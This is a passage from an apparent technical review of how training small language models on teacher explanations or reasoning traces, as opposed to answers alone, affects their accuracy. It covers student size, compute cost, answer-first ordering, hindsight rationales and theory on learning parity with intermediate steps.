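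In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) directly studied the effect of student size. Their teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has a reasoning mode that can be turned on or off. They ran each prompt in both modes, getting an ordinary reply with reasoning off and a reasoning trace plus a reply with it on. They then trained Qwen2.5 students of five sizes on one version or the other, using a general collection of 1.3 million prompts. A panel of three other models marked the final answers.

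The table gives average accuracy on two groups of three multiple-choice tests. The general group covers common sense, elementary science and miscellaneous knowledge. The mathematical group includes the algebra problems that Ling and colleagues collected.

| Student size (parameters) | General: ordinary replies | General: reasoning traces | Change (points) | Maths: ordinary replies | Maths: reasoning traces | Change (points) |
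|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.6% | 43.5% | −6.1 | 28.6% | 29.9% | +1.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 65.2% | 65.0% | −0.2 | 41.2% | 56.1% | +14.8 |
| 3 billion | 72.0% | 75.6% | +3.6 | 60.3% | 70.9% | +10.6 |
| 7 billion | 79.1% | 84.2% | +5.2 | 63.9% | 85.7% | +21.8 |
| 14 billion | 82.3% | 90.4% | +8.1 | 76.2% | 90.9% | +14.7 |

On general questions, training on the traces lowered the score of the student with 0.5 billion parameters but clearly raised the scores of those with 3 billion or more, and the effect rose steadily with student size. On mathematical questions, every student gained, though the smallest gained very little. Small students may do badly because they imitate the length of a trace without making progress on the problem. Boizard and colleagues found that wrong responses were 1.5 to 2 times as long as correct ones, and that smaller students often followed dead ends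 or restated the problem.

The 21.8-point gain depends heavily on the training questions. When Boizard and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300,000 mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter student trained on ordinary replies scored 78.9% on the mathematical tests, 15 points more than with the general collection. The student trained on traces scored 87.3%, less than two points more than with the general collection, so the gain from traces shrank to 8.4 points.

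Training on traces of mathematics also lowered the smaller students' scores on the general multiple-choice tests. The 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 14.9 points lower than its counterpart trained on ordinary replies to the same problems, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 8.1 points lower. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 8.7 points higher when trained on traces. Tuning a small model for one exam may therefore reduce its accuracy on another, even when a larger model improves on both.

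### What counted as an answer

The ordinary replies in Boizard and colleagues' study often contain explanations, so neither arm is answer-only training as defined here. For example, when a prompt asks whether a Canadian lottery described in a passage was popular in the 1970s, the teacher's ordinary reply is no, because the lottery began in 1982. For a problem about the limit of an expression, the ordinary reply works through the algebra in 1,417 characters, while the version with a trace has 11,225. Some replies do give only the answer, in a sentence.

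The experiment therefore measures what a long trace adds to a reply that may already explain the answer. It could underestimate the total benefit of explanations, because students in both arms learned from worked solutions. It could also miss cases where even a short explanation does worse than an answer alone, as in many of Zhu and colleagues' datasets. Both studies include Winogrande, a test in which the model has to work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Zhu and colleagues found mistakes there when their student wrote explanations. If traces did better than ordinary replies in Boizard and colleagues' general group, that would not contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding, because an answer alone might have done better than either.

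Turning on the teacher's reasoning mode can change its final answer as well as the text before it. On hard mathematics problems, the reasoning traces probably end in the correct answer more often than the ordinary replies do. So some of the gain may come from more accurate answers in the training data, even though the same teacher wrote both versions.

In *Leveraging Reasoning Model Answers to Enhance Non-Reasoning Model Capability*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on a reasoning model's replies with the reasoning traces removed. Their dataset had about 1.3 million examples, and they compared four kinds of training text.

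| Training text | GPQA Diamond | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies from public datasets | 34.3% | 83.7% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1's final replies, without traces | 40.3% | 92.2% | 82.5% |
| Summaries of R1's traces, followed by its final replies | 47.7% | 91.4% | 81.0% |
| Ordinary replies from DeepSeek-V3 | 47.9% | 90.2% | 70.1% |

Training on R1's final replies alone raised accuracy by 6 points on GPQA's graduate science questions and 8.5 on grade-school mathematics, so a student model can benefit from a reasoning model without seeing its traces. Wang and colleagues describe these replies as concise, because much of the detailed working stays in the trace. Adding a summary of that working raised the GPQA score by another 7.4 points. However, ordinary replies from DeepSeek-V3, which does not produce separate traces, did just as well on GPQA. The gain on that test may therefore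 come from a moderate amount of visible working, whichever kind of model writes it.

There was no such benefit on MMLU's broad knowledge questions, where training on the V3 replies lowered the score by more than 12 points. Wang and colleagues do not explain this drop. The arms differ in both the writer of the text and the amount of explanation, and none used full traces or bare answers, so the study cannot isolate the effect of explaining.

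*ReasonMed* (2025) compared short and long explanations in medicine by training Qwen2.5-7B on concise summaries of reasoning, on full reasoning, or on both. Overall accuracy across several sets of medical questions was 67.0% with summaries, 69.1% with full reasoning and 69.6% with both. Full reasoning added only about two points over summaries, far less than the 21.8 points that traces added on mathematics for a student model of the same size.

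### The comparison at equal compute

The long traces in Boizard and colleagues' study are 5 to 20 times as long as the ordinary replies. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If traces are ten times as long, training a 3-billion-parameter student on them takes about as much computation as training a 30-billion-parameter student on ordinary replies to the same prompts. Someone with a fixed amount of computation could therefore train a larger model on ordinary replies instead.

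Boizard and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, training a larger model on ordinary replies was usually a better use of computation than training a smaller one on traces. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on ordinary replies scored 79.1% on the general tests, compared with 75.6% for a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces, and needed a fifth of the training computation. It also took less computation to run, because the students trained on traces wrote responses to these questions that were 10 to 15 times as long. The results were similar with a different teacher, Nemotron-Super-49B, and Gemma 3 students.

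Traces compared more favorably with ordinary replies on questions without answer options. On open-ended mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on traces roughly matched a 7-billion-parameter student trained on ordinary replies, but training the smaller student took 1.6 times as much compute. Boizard and colleagues are not entirely consistent about larger students on these questions. In one passage they put ordinary replies ahead at every training budget, but in another they report that students of 7 billion parameters and above did best with traces.

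The equal-compute comparison is also incomplete for the most accurate models. No student trained on ordinary replies from the general collection scored above 76.2% on the mathematical multiple-choice tests, while the 7-billion-parameter student trained on traces scored 85.7%. A student trained on ordinary replies would need at least 35 billion parameters to match that student's training compute, but the largest student in the study has 14 billion. Boizard and colleagues fitted curves to their results to estimate how larger students would do. Their conclusion is well supported where both kinds of student were trained with similar compute, but less certain for the most accurate models.

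Since the ordinary replies contain explanations, this comparison is mainly evidence for short explanations over long ones, and doesn't show that bare answers are the best use of a budget. Boizard and colleagues also found that training on ordinary replies for the first 75% of the examples and on traces for the last 25% captured most of the gain from traces on open-ended mathematics, with less compute. The exceptions were the two smallest students on general multiple-choice questions.

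### What the student already knows

The Qwen2.5 students in that study were base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and work through problems. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) used versions of the same models that already had this training. They fine-tuned students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on teachers' explanations of mathematics problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. In most cases the students did worse than before the fine-tuning.

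This result is compatible with Boizard and colleagues' gains in mathematics because the baselines differ. Boizard and colleagues compared two ways of training a base model, while Kajitsuka and colleagues compared further training with none. A model that already reasons well about mathematics can lose some of that ability when trained to imitate another model's explanations. Kajitsuka and colleagues did not test training on answers alone, which might have done as much harm or more. They also found that settings with fewer updates to the model's parameters caused less harm, so the fine-tuning process may be one cause.

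Explanations did help these students on tasks where the teachers scored much higher. Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average. Most students improved on most tasks, but on four or five tasks, depending on the pair of teachers, explanations helped little or lowered scores.

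Explanations from a stronger model do not always produce a better student. *MI-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that small students often fail to benefit from long traces and can do better with short explanations. Kajitsuka and colleagues found the same problem on some puzzles, but when two teachers differed greatly in accuracy, the more accurate one produced students that were as good or better. Much of that teacher's advantage came from solving more of the training questions, which gave its students more correct explanations to learn from. When they restricted both teachers to questions that both had solved, the students generally did worse.

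The case for teacher-written explanations is strongest in multi-step mathematics, when the student model has not yet learned to work through such problems. There the gains are large for students of about 1.5 billion parameters or more. Gains in school science are smaller, and in medicine there is still no evidence of a gain over training on answers alone. On general multiple-choice questions, long reasoning traces help students of 3 billion parameters or more compared with ordinary replies, but training on them and generating them takes far more compute. For easy classification tasks, or for a student that already scores well, training on answers alone is safer.

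## Does the gain remain when the model answers without writing an explanation?

Most of the gains from teacher-written explanations came from student models that wrote out their reasoning during the test. The gain from training alone is $S_{ED} - S_{AD}$ in the earlier formula, where both models answer directly. This gain averaged eight points in one study of small models on common-sense and elementary science questions, but it is close to zero in newer models of about 8 billion parameters.

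### Putting the answer first

Wadhwa and colleagues fine-tuned three student models, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, the largest of which has roughly 2 billion parameters. They used CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, OpenBookQA, which has four, and QuaRel, which has two. QuaRel's questions are about how one physical quantity affects another, such as how roughness affects friction. The teacher model had access to the correct answers, and its explanations averaged 36 tokens.

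| Questions | Student | Answer-only | Explanation-first | Answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | GPT-2 | 63.1% | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| | Phi-1.5 | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 70.6% | 72.6% |
| OpenBookQA | GPT-2 | 60.2% | 69.7% | 70.3% |
| | Phi-1.5 | 56.8% | 63.5% | 72.5% |
| | Gemma-2B | 58.2% | 65.9% | 68.9% |
| QuaRel | GPT-2 | 59.1% | 66.3% | 71.0% |
| | Phi-1.5 | 76.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
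| | Gemma-2B | 73.4% | 74.9% | 78.2% |

Training on explanations beat answer-only training in all nine rows, whether the explanation or the answer came first. The average gain was 5.0 points with the explanation first and 8.3 points with the answer first. Extra computation during the test cannot explain the 8.3-point gain, just as it cannot explain the answer-first gain on ScienceQA.

The advantage of answer-first over explanation-first training is smaller and less certain. For GPT-2 on OpenBookQA, it is about half a percentage point, or three questions out of 500, and Wadhwa and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between training runs. Still, answer-first training scores higher in every row of the table.

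Other experiments had mixed results. On ScienceQA, answer-first training raised accuracy in one of two experiments and lowered it in the other. Explanation-first training lowered the CommonsenseQA score of Ho and colleagues' larger student model.

Wadhwa and colleagues also examined at which layer GPT-2 settles on an answer. They used a probe that converts the state at each layer into a probability for each possible answer, and looked only at questions that all three versions of the model answered correctly. The answer-first version gave the correct option a probability above 0.6 by layer 32 in 80% of these questions. The explanation-first version reached this point at about layer 39 and the answer-only version at about layer 44. Answer-first training seems to make the choice easier for the network. However, the analysis covers only one student model and excludes the questions on which the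 versions disagreed, which produce the gain.

### Which parts of the explanation matter

Extra computation could still account for the smaller gain from writing the explanation before the answer. To test this, Wadhwa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to produce a fixed number of meaningless placeholder tokens before its answer. Accuracy rose with up to about 11 placeholders, levelled off and then fell. It never reached the accuracy achieved with real explanations, so the words in the explanations also contributed. Zhu and colleagues' larger student model got no clear benefit from blank sequences.

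The researchers then tried shuffling the words of each explanation and reducing it to a few key words. This table shows scores averaged across the three students.

| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.5% | 58.4% | 69.8% |
| Explanation, then answer | 69.5% | 66.4% | 73.7% |
| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 26.6% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
| Answer, then explanation | 72.0% | 70.6% | 76.9% |
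| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 71.0% | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| Answer, then 15 key tokens | 73.3% | 71.5% | 77.7% |
| Answer, then the same tokens shuffled | 72.8% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
| Answer, then words picked by people | not tested | not tested | 73.4% |
| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 67.0% | 58.4% | 69.2% |

Shuffling lowered scores by an average of 37 points for the explanation-first students and about one point for the answer-first students. The earlier loss functions imply that an answer-first student needs only $p(a \mid x)$ in the test, so it can pick the right letter even if it writes scrambled text badly.

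An explanation-first student must write its own *r* before it answers. In scrambled text, earlier words barely help predict the next one, so the student cannot reproduce the text that preceded the correct letter in training. It has to choose an answer after a string of nearly random words. On QuaRel, where guessing gives 50%, these students scored between 20.5% and 45.3%. Many of their responses probably contained no readable answer.

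Hiding words had a similar effect. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced between 10% and 90% of each explanation with a mask symbol. Masking up to about 20% did little harm, whether the explanation came before or after the answer. With the explanation first, accuracy fell quickly from 40% masking onwards and was below the answer-only score at 60%. The student models often wrote mask symbols until they reached the output limit. With the answer first, some of the gain remained until more than 60% of the words were masked, after which the score returned to the answer-only level.

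The researchers chose the key tokens using integrated gradients, which estimates how much each token in an explanation contributes to the model's answer. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would pitch a baseball faster, the selected words include "strength", "throw" and "faster". Lists like this worked about as well as full explanations, even in random order. Words that crowdworkers picked as important gave about half of the gain on QuaRel. Words that merely resembled the answer gave no gain, so adding related text after the answer was not enough to help these students.

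The answer-first students seem to have learned which ideas connect a question to its answer, such as strength in the bodybuilder example. A model can learn this as well from a list of words as from a sentence, so the students did not need to learn how to follow an argument.

The explanation-first students may not have learned much reasoning either. Because the teacher already had the answer, its explanations sometimes began with it. The one for the baseball question, for example, starts with the statement that the answer is B. A student that imitates this text gives its answer in the first few words and then justifies it.

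### When the explanation comes from hindsight

Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, found a similar effect of order in larger models. The model reads a person's medical history and predicts whether that person will be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. Unlike an exam question, which a good student can work out, a medical history often leaves the outcome uncertain. The records are also sparse, averaging fewer than 18 of 1,167 possible entries.

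GPT-5.4 wrote the training explanations after seeing both the record and the outcome. The researchers trained models to write the answer alone, a free paragraph followed by the answer, or a three-step argument followed by the answer. Combining these three targets with three training-set sizes, four learning rates, two student models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and seven ways of generating the output gave 504 configurations.

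Their main measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who develops the disease than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Ties count as half:

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

Here $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the two people's scores. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The mean was 0.734 with answers alone, 0.604 with free explanations first and 0.592 with three-step explanations first. Increasing the training records from about 1,500 to 15,300 widened the gap. It raised the answer-only mean from 0.707 to 0.771, but added only 0.03 with free explanations and almost nothing with three-step ones.

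The 504 configurations are not fully independent, because they come from 72 trained models, each run in seven ways on the same 853 people. But the difference is too large and consistent to be an accident of one setting. It also appears in plain accuracy, which is easier to compare with an exam score. By Su and colleagues' error counts, the best answer-only configuration classified 729 people correctly (85.5%), and the best one with free explanations classified 655 correctly (76.8%). Predicting that nobody would develop dementia would have been correct for 664.

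In separate runs with fixed settings, the researchers moved the same free explanations to after the answer.

| Student | Answer-only | Explanation-first | Answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

The loss disappeared, and the answer-first scores were slightly higher than the answer-only scores, though with 853 people, differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could be chance. Training on the explanations was therefore not itself harmful. A clinical expert who read a sample of them judged them medically accurate and faithful to the records.

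Su and colleagues attribute the loss to hindsight. In training, the answer follows an explanation written by a teacher that already knew the outcome. In the test, the student has to write the explanation without knowing the outcome, then base its answer on it. For someone who developed dementia, the teacher picks out plausible causes, but many people with the same risk factors stay healthy. A student can learn to write such explanations without learning what separates people who develop dementia from those who don't.

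The errors fit this account. The best free-explanation model was wrong about 119 people whom the best answer-only model got right. It predicted dementia for 77 people who stayed free of it, treating signs such as smoking, high body weight or weak cognitive scores as sufficient. It missed real cases in the other 42 because their records contained no explicit dementia code.

However, hindsight cannot be the whole cause. The teacher in Wadhwa and colleagues' study also knew the answers, and the explanation-first students still gained. In Zhu and colleagues' study, explanations lowered accuracy on 11 of 18 datasets even though the teacher did not see the answers. The student's ability to write a good explanation from the question alone may matter more. It can often do this for a question about bodybuilders, but not for a medical history compatible with either outcome. Su and colleagues did not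 try training on explanations written without knowledge of the outcome, which would test the hindsight account directly.

Part of the gap may also come from the way they measured risk. The probability of an answer is an average over all the explanations the model might write:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

An answer-only model estimates the left-hand side directly. An explanation-first model writes one explanation *r*, and the researchers take its risk score from the answer that follows. Suppose a person's true risk of dementia is 30%. If an ideal explanation-first model samples its text, its explanation would support dementia three times in ten, with a score near 100%, and oppose it the other seven times, with a score near 0%. These scores would be right on average, but ranking people by one score each would work badly.

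This fits the smaller gap on F1, which depends only on the final yes or no. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of real cases found. The mean F1 was 0.332 for answer-only training and 0.284 for free explanations. In a smaller check on heart disease and stroke, the two measures disagreed. Answer-only training had the better ROC-AUC, 0.669 against 0.632, but the worse F1, 0.056 against 0.181, because that model found only about 5 of 171 real cases. A multiple-choice exam also scores only the final choice, so explanations would probably reduce exam accuracy less than the ROC-AUC figures suggest.

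A study of tabular data supports the idea that explanations do less harm when they describe what separates the groups. In *TLRD*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three students of 8 to 12 billion parameters to predict loan defaults and to predict people's type of job from their dating profiles. The teacher again knew the answers. Students trained to write ordinary explanations before answering had average F1 scores of 21.2 on loans and 47.8 on jobs, compared with 25.1 and 54.3 for students trained on answers alone. The researchers then gave the teacher statistics for each group and similar past cases, and had it discuss them in a fixed structure. Students trained on these explanations scored 25.7 and 55.3, about the same as with answer-only training, although they didn't see the statistics or past cases during the test.

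### Switching reasoning off

A switchable reasoning mode lets researchers test the same trained model with and without a written explanation. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on Apertus 1.5, an open model developed mainly at two Swiss universities. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version on 7.4 million conversations, many of which included images or audio. About a third of the conversations had a reasoning trace, which the researchers kept in one arm and removed in the other, leaving the prompts and visible answers identical. They trained each arm three times with different random seeds.

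The table shows how far the model trained with traces scored above or below the model trained without them. The model trained without traces always had reasoning off.

| Test | Trained with traces, reasoning off | Trained with traces, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | −1.6 | −3.5 |
| MMLU, with step-by-step prompting | +5.3 | +9.0 |
| Global-MMLU (many languages) | −0.9 | +4.7 |
| GSM8K | +0.8 | +6.6 |
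| MATH | +3.8 | +16.2 |
| ScienceQA, with pictures | −2.8 | +7.1 |
| MMMU, with pictures | −1.4 | +7.3 |
| Average of 16 text tests | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Average of 14 image tests | −2.2 | +3.8 |

With reasoning off, training on traces made no difference to the average text score and lowered the average image score by 2.2 points, with a drop for all three seeds. With reasoning on, the same model gained on most of the image tests and much more on mathematics. The average text score rose by only 0.2 points because large losses on other tests nearly cancelled the gains. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell by 14 points, mostly because about a quarter of the traces became repetitive and never finished.

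Turning reasoning off does not guarantee a direct answer, as Wu, Cao and colleagues' token counts showed. Xu and colleagues found an example in MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in several languages. The model trained without traces usually replied with only the final number, in a median of four words, and scored between 27% and 39% depending on the seed. The model trained with traces scored 69.9%, but it wrote out its working in the visible reply even with reasoning off, so the researchers left MGSM out of the average. Visible working may also explain some of the gains on MATH and on MMLU with step-by-step prompting. On the five other tests of general knowledge, four of them multilingual or regional, scores with reasoning off fell by 0.9 to 2.4 points.

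As in Boizard and colleagues' study, neither arm was trained strictly on answers alone, so the experiment measures what long traces add to ordinary replies. The arm with traces also had about 40% more training tokens and updates.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Understanding*, come closer to the comparison in the formula. They built TAR-Bench, a set of 960 questions and other tasks about 80 short traffic videos, and a separate training set with a reasoning trace for every answer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with and without the traces. The score averages ten tasks and mixes accuracy with measures of text similarity and timing. It was 52.9% for answer-only training, 53.9% for training with traces but answering directly, and 54.4% when the model trained with traces also wrote out its reasoning. The total gain therefore splits as

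$$54.4 - 52.9 = (53.9 - 52.9) + (54.4 - 53.9) = 1.0 + 0.5$$

Two-thirds of the gain remains when the model answers directly, but the gain is small to begin with. On the plain multiple-choice task, training with traces raised the score from 83.8% to 87.1% when the model answered directly, but only to 84.6% when it wrote out its reasoning first. That task has only 80 questions, so a difference of 3.3 points is less than three questions. On yes-or-no questions, the score fell from 88.1% to 87.7% with direct answers but rose to 91.3% with reasoning first. A second model, Cosmos-Reason2-8B, averaged 55.7% after training with traces when it answered directly and 54.5% when it reasoned first. These results are too close and too mixed to show a reliable benefit on exam-style questions.

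### Losing the ability to explain

Neither study tests a model that was trained only on answers but writes out its reasoning in the test, which is the remaining cell of the earlier table. This combination may be hard to test because answer-only training can damage a model's ability to explain.

Liang and colleagues asked their answer-only models to justify their predictions. Many of the responses were malformed or still contained only a label. When Gemma 3-12B did give reasons on the job-prediction task, its score fell from 58.7 to 49.0, slightly below its score of 50.3 before any fine-tuning. In one case it classified a person with a master's degree as a student, citing the mention of a master's programme in the profile. *CLSGen* (2026) reports that the text written by a model trained only to classify began to deteriorate as soon as training started, and that the model could barely produce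 meaningful text after the eleventh pass through the data.

Reasoning models can stop writing reasoning traces even when the training answers include explanations. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. Each target contained a short explanation and the answer, but not the separate trace that these models normally write first. The models quickly began to skip the trace or leave it empty. In several settings, accuracy stayed high on the responses that still had a complete trace, so the models had mostly kept their ability to reason but were using it less often. Excluding the missing trace from the training loss prevented much of the damage and required no new traces from a teacher.

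If a model trained only on answers scores worse than one trained on explanations when both are asked to reason, the cause may be that answer-only fine-tuning suppressed the first model's reasoning, not that the second learned something from the explanations. Researchers can check by counting how many responses contain any reasoning and scoring those separately, as Twist and colleagues did.

### From small students to current models

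When models answer without writing an explanation, the gain from training on explanations is smaller in newer and larger models. It averaged 8.3 points in Wadhwa and colleagues' small student models. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was 0.02 to 0.03 ROC-AUC on disease prediction and one point on traffic videos. For Apertus 1.5, also in this size range, it was zero on text and slightly negative on images.

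One plausible reason is that larger models have already learned most of what a short explanation could teach them. The small student models gained from training on a few words that link a question to its answer. Apertus 1.5 was trained on roughly 19 trillion tokens before fine-tuning, and had probably already learned that bodybuilders are strong. Explanations might still help such a model with specialised facts that were rare in its training data, but none of these experiments tests that.

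The designs also differ, so size may not be the only cause. Wadhwa and colleagues put short explanations after the answer, so the student model learned to answer first, as it must in a direct test. Apertus 1.5 was trained on long traces placed before the answer and then tested without them. Of the studies here, only Su and colleagues tried answer-first training on models of this size, and their task has no answer that a student model could work out. The missing experiment would train one copy of a current model on exam questions with answers alone and another with short explanations after the answers, then have both answer directly.

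The finding about order does not apply to every kind of question either. Wadhwa and colleagues' questions mostly need one connecting idea, which a model can apply before it writes anything. On the mathematics tests for Apertus 1.5, which need long calculations, training on traces and then reasoning before answering added 7 to 18 points, far more than the training added with reasoning off. On exams that need long calculations, most of the benefit of training on explanations depends on letting the model write before it answers.

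## Why might the steps to an answer be easier to learn than the answer?

There are two theoretical reasons to expect written steps to help most with long calculations. First, a model that writes out its steps at test time can perform more operations one after another than a model that answers at once. Second, a function that is hard to learn from its final outputs may be a chain of functions that are each easy to learn. Only the second is a reason to train on explanations, since a prompt can also make a model write out its steps.

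### More operations than layers

A transformer does the work within each layer in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many operations it can do in sequence, each using the previous result. Writing down an intermediate result lifts this limit, because the model can read the result back and use all its layers again for the next operation.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a version of this argument for transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. When such a transformer answers directly, it can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. If it writes *T* steps first, it can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve, provided the vectors representing its tokens grow slowly with input length.

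Writing out steps helps a model more when there are enough of them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that transformers gain little if the number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, but gain more on sequential problems if it is proportional to the length itself. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly the difference between 10 steps and 1,000.

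These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them. They also matter little for short exam calculations. The car question needs two additions and a division, and the additions can happen in parallel, so a model with dozens of layers has enough of them to solve it without writing anything. For such questions, steps are more likely to help by making the answer easier to learn.

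### A hidden subset of bits

A transformer can compute the answer to the parity problem in one pass but has great difficulty learning how. The model is given a string of *n* bits, each 0 or 1. The answer depends only on the bits in *k* positions, which are the same for every string, and the model has to learn which positions they are. The answer is 1 if those bits sum to an odd number and 0 if the sum is even. Here are four training examples in which the hidden positions are 2, 3 and 6.

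| Bits 1 to 6 | Running totals (1 = odd, 0 = even) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 1 1 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 1 0 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 0 1 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

A learner that trains on the answers alone and knows that three positions matter has 20 possible subsets to test. Two of them fit all four examples: the correct one, and positions 1, 3 and 4. Bit 5 also happens to equal the answer in every row, which could mislead the learner. Over many examples, a subset with two correct positions and one wrong one predicts the answer half the time, no better than a subset with no correct positions. Gradient training makes small changes that lower the loss, so it gets almost no signal about which positions matter.

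The running totals let a learner find the hidden positions one at a time. Only bit 2 equals the first total in every row. The second total differs from the first exactly when bit 3 is 1, and the third differs from the second exactly when bit 6 is 1. With 20 bits and six hidden positions, a learner given only the answers would have to search 38,760 subsets, while a learner given the running totals compares only 20 bits at each of six steps.

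Yet the answers contain enough information to identify the right subset, even though gradient training has difficulty finding it. A wrong subset fits each new example with probability one half, so 25 examples would almost always eliminate all 38,759 wrong ones. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, would quickly find the right subset from about that many answers.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, trained small transformers on this version of the problem with 10,000 examples. Most reached perfect accuracy within 1,000 passes through the data when trained on answers alone, but five passes were enough when the examples included running totals. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, used 32 bits with 16 hidden positions. A transformer the size of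 BERT learned nothing from answers alone in more than two million training steps, but learned the task easily when the targets included intermediate results.

Both groups also proved that the gap can be exponential. Wen and colleagues showed that the number of answer-only examples needed to beat guessing grows exponentially with *k*, while the number needed with running totals is nearly proportional to *n*. The lower bound assumes limited memory and a fixed number of passes through the data, so 1,000 passes could still succeed. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) finds a similar gap in training time. Gradient training needs many iterations to learn parity without the steps, but can learn it in a single update with them.

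### From bits to an exam question

The car question contains the numbers 150, 2, 90 and 1. Suppose a learner knows only that the solution combines them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For the first operation, it can choose any ordered pair of numbers and any of the four operations, which gives 48 possibilities. Three numbers then remain for the second operation, which gives 24 possibilities, and two remain for the third, which gives 8.

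A learner given only the answer has to search through whole sequences of operations, and there are 48 × 24 × 8 = 9,216 of them, although many are equivalent. If it is also given the steps 150 + 90 = 240, 2 + 1 = 3 and 240 ÷ 3 = 80, it can find each operation separately. As in the parity problem, the possibilities for each step are then added instead of multiplied, which gives 48 + 24 + 8 = 80.

The advantage should be smaller on a real exam than in the parity problem. A language model has usually learned about average speed before fine-tuning, so it does not start with 9,216 equally likely methods. Wrong methods can also come close to the right answer, as when averaging the two speeds gives 82.5, which gives training some signal.

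### Two bits per answer

Fernandes and colleagues trained on 1,514 bar-exam questions. With four options per question, each answer letter supplies two bits (log₂ 4), so the answers supply at most 3,028 bits in total, about the storage space of 379 characters of plain text. They supply less if the model already favours the right option. A correct letter to which the model already gives a probability of 0.7 supplies only about half a bit.

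An explanation can carry much more information than an answer alone, but the extra information doesn't necessarily help a model learn. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 15 bits, so a 40-token explanation could carry about 600. A string of 40 random tokens would carry that much, but a model would learn nothing about the exam from it. Shuffling an explanation also raises its information content, by making it harder to predict, yet Wadhwa and colleagues' student models did worse on average with shuffled explanations than with intact ones.

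Training text helps a model learn the right method if it distinguishes that method from wrong ones. For example, averaging the speeds of the two legs of a trip gives the correct average speed whenever both legs take the same time. If that is true of 95% of the training questions, only one answer in 20 reveals the mistake, and a model would need to see 59 questions to have a 95% chance of encountering one that does. A single worked solution reveals it, because it adds distances and times instead of averaging speeds.

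Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, give a measure of this difference. For a correct rule $h_*$ and a wrong rule $h$, it is

$$I(h_*, h) = -\log \Pr_x[\,h_* \text{ and } h \text{ give the same steps and the same answer}\,]$$

The probability that the wrong rule fits all of *m* training examples is then $e^{-mI}$. In the car example, *I* is −log 0.95, or about 0.05, when the learner sees only answers. When the learner also sees the steps, *I* is infinite because the two methods never produce the same steps.

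If there is a finite set *H* of candidate rules, the number of examples sufficient to bring the error rate down to ε with probability 1 − δ is

$$m = \frac{\log|H| + \log(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

where $I(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest value of *I* among the rules that answer wrongly more than a fraction ε of the time. This value is never below ε, so steps cannot make the guarantee worse than the usual one for answers alone. Steps that have nothing to do with the answer do not improve it either, however long they are. Both statements assume that one of the candidate rules produces every answer and every step in the data.

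### How many examples the theory requires

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting closer to how language models write. A fixed rule maps the text so far to the next token. Applying it *T* times gives *T* tokens, the last of which is the answer. An answer-only learner sees just the question and the last token, while a learner with steps also sees the tokens in between.

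The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the set of candidate rules is. Joshi and colleagues measure this by the VC dimension, *d*, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label with 0s and 1s in every possible combination. With answers alone, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to *Td*, where *T* is the number of tokens in each solution, but with steps it grows at most in proportion to *d* log *T*. Steps help because *m* written solutions provide *mT* examples of predicting the next token, while a bare answer leaves up to $2^T$ possible hidden texts between the question and the answer.

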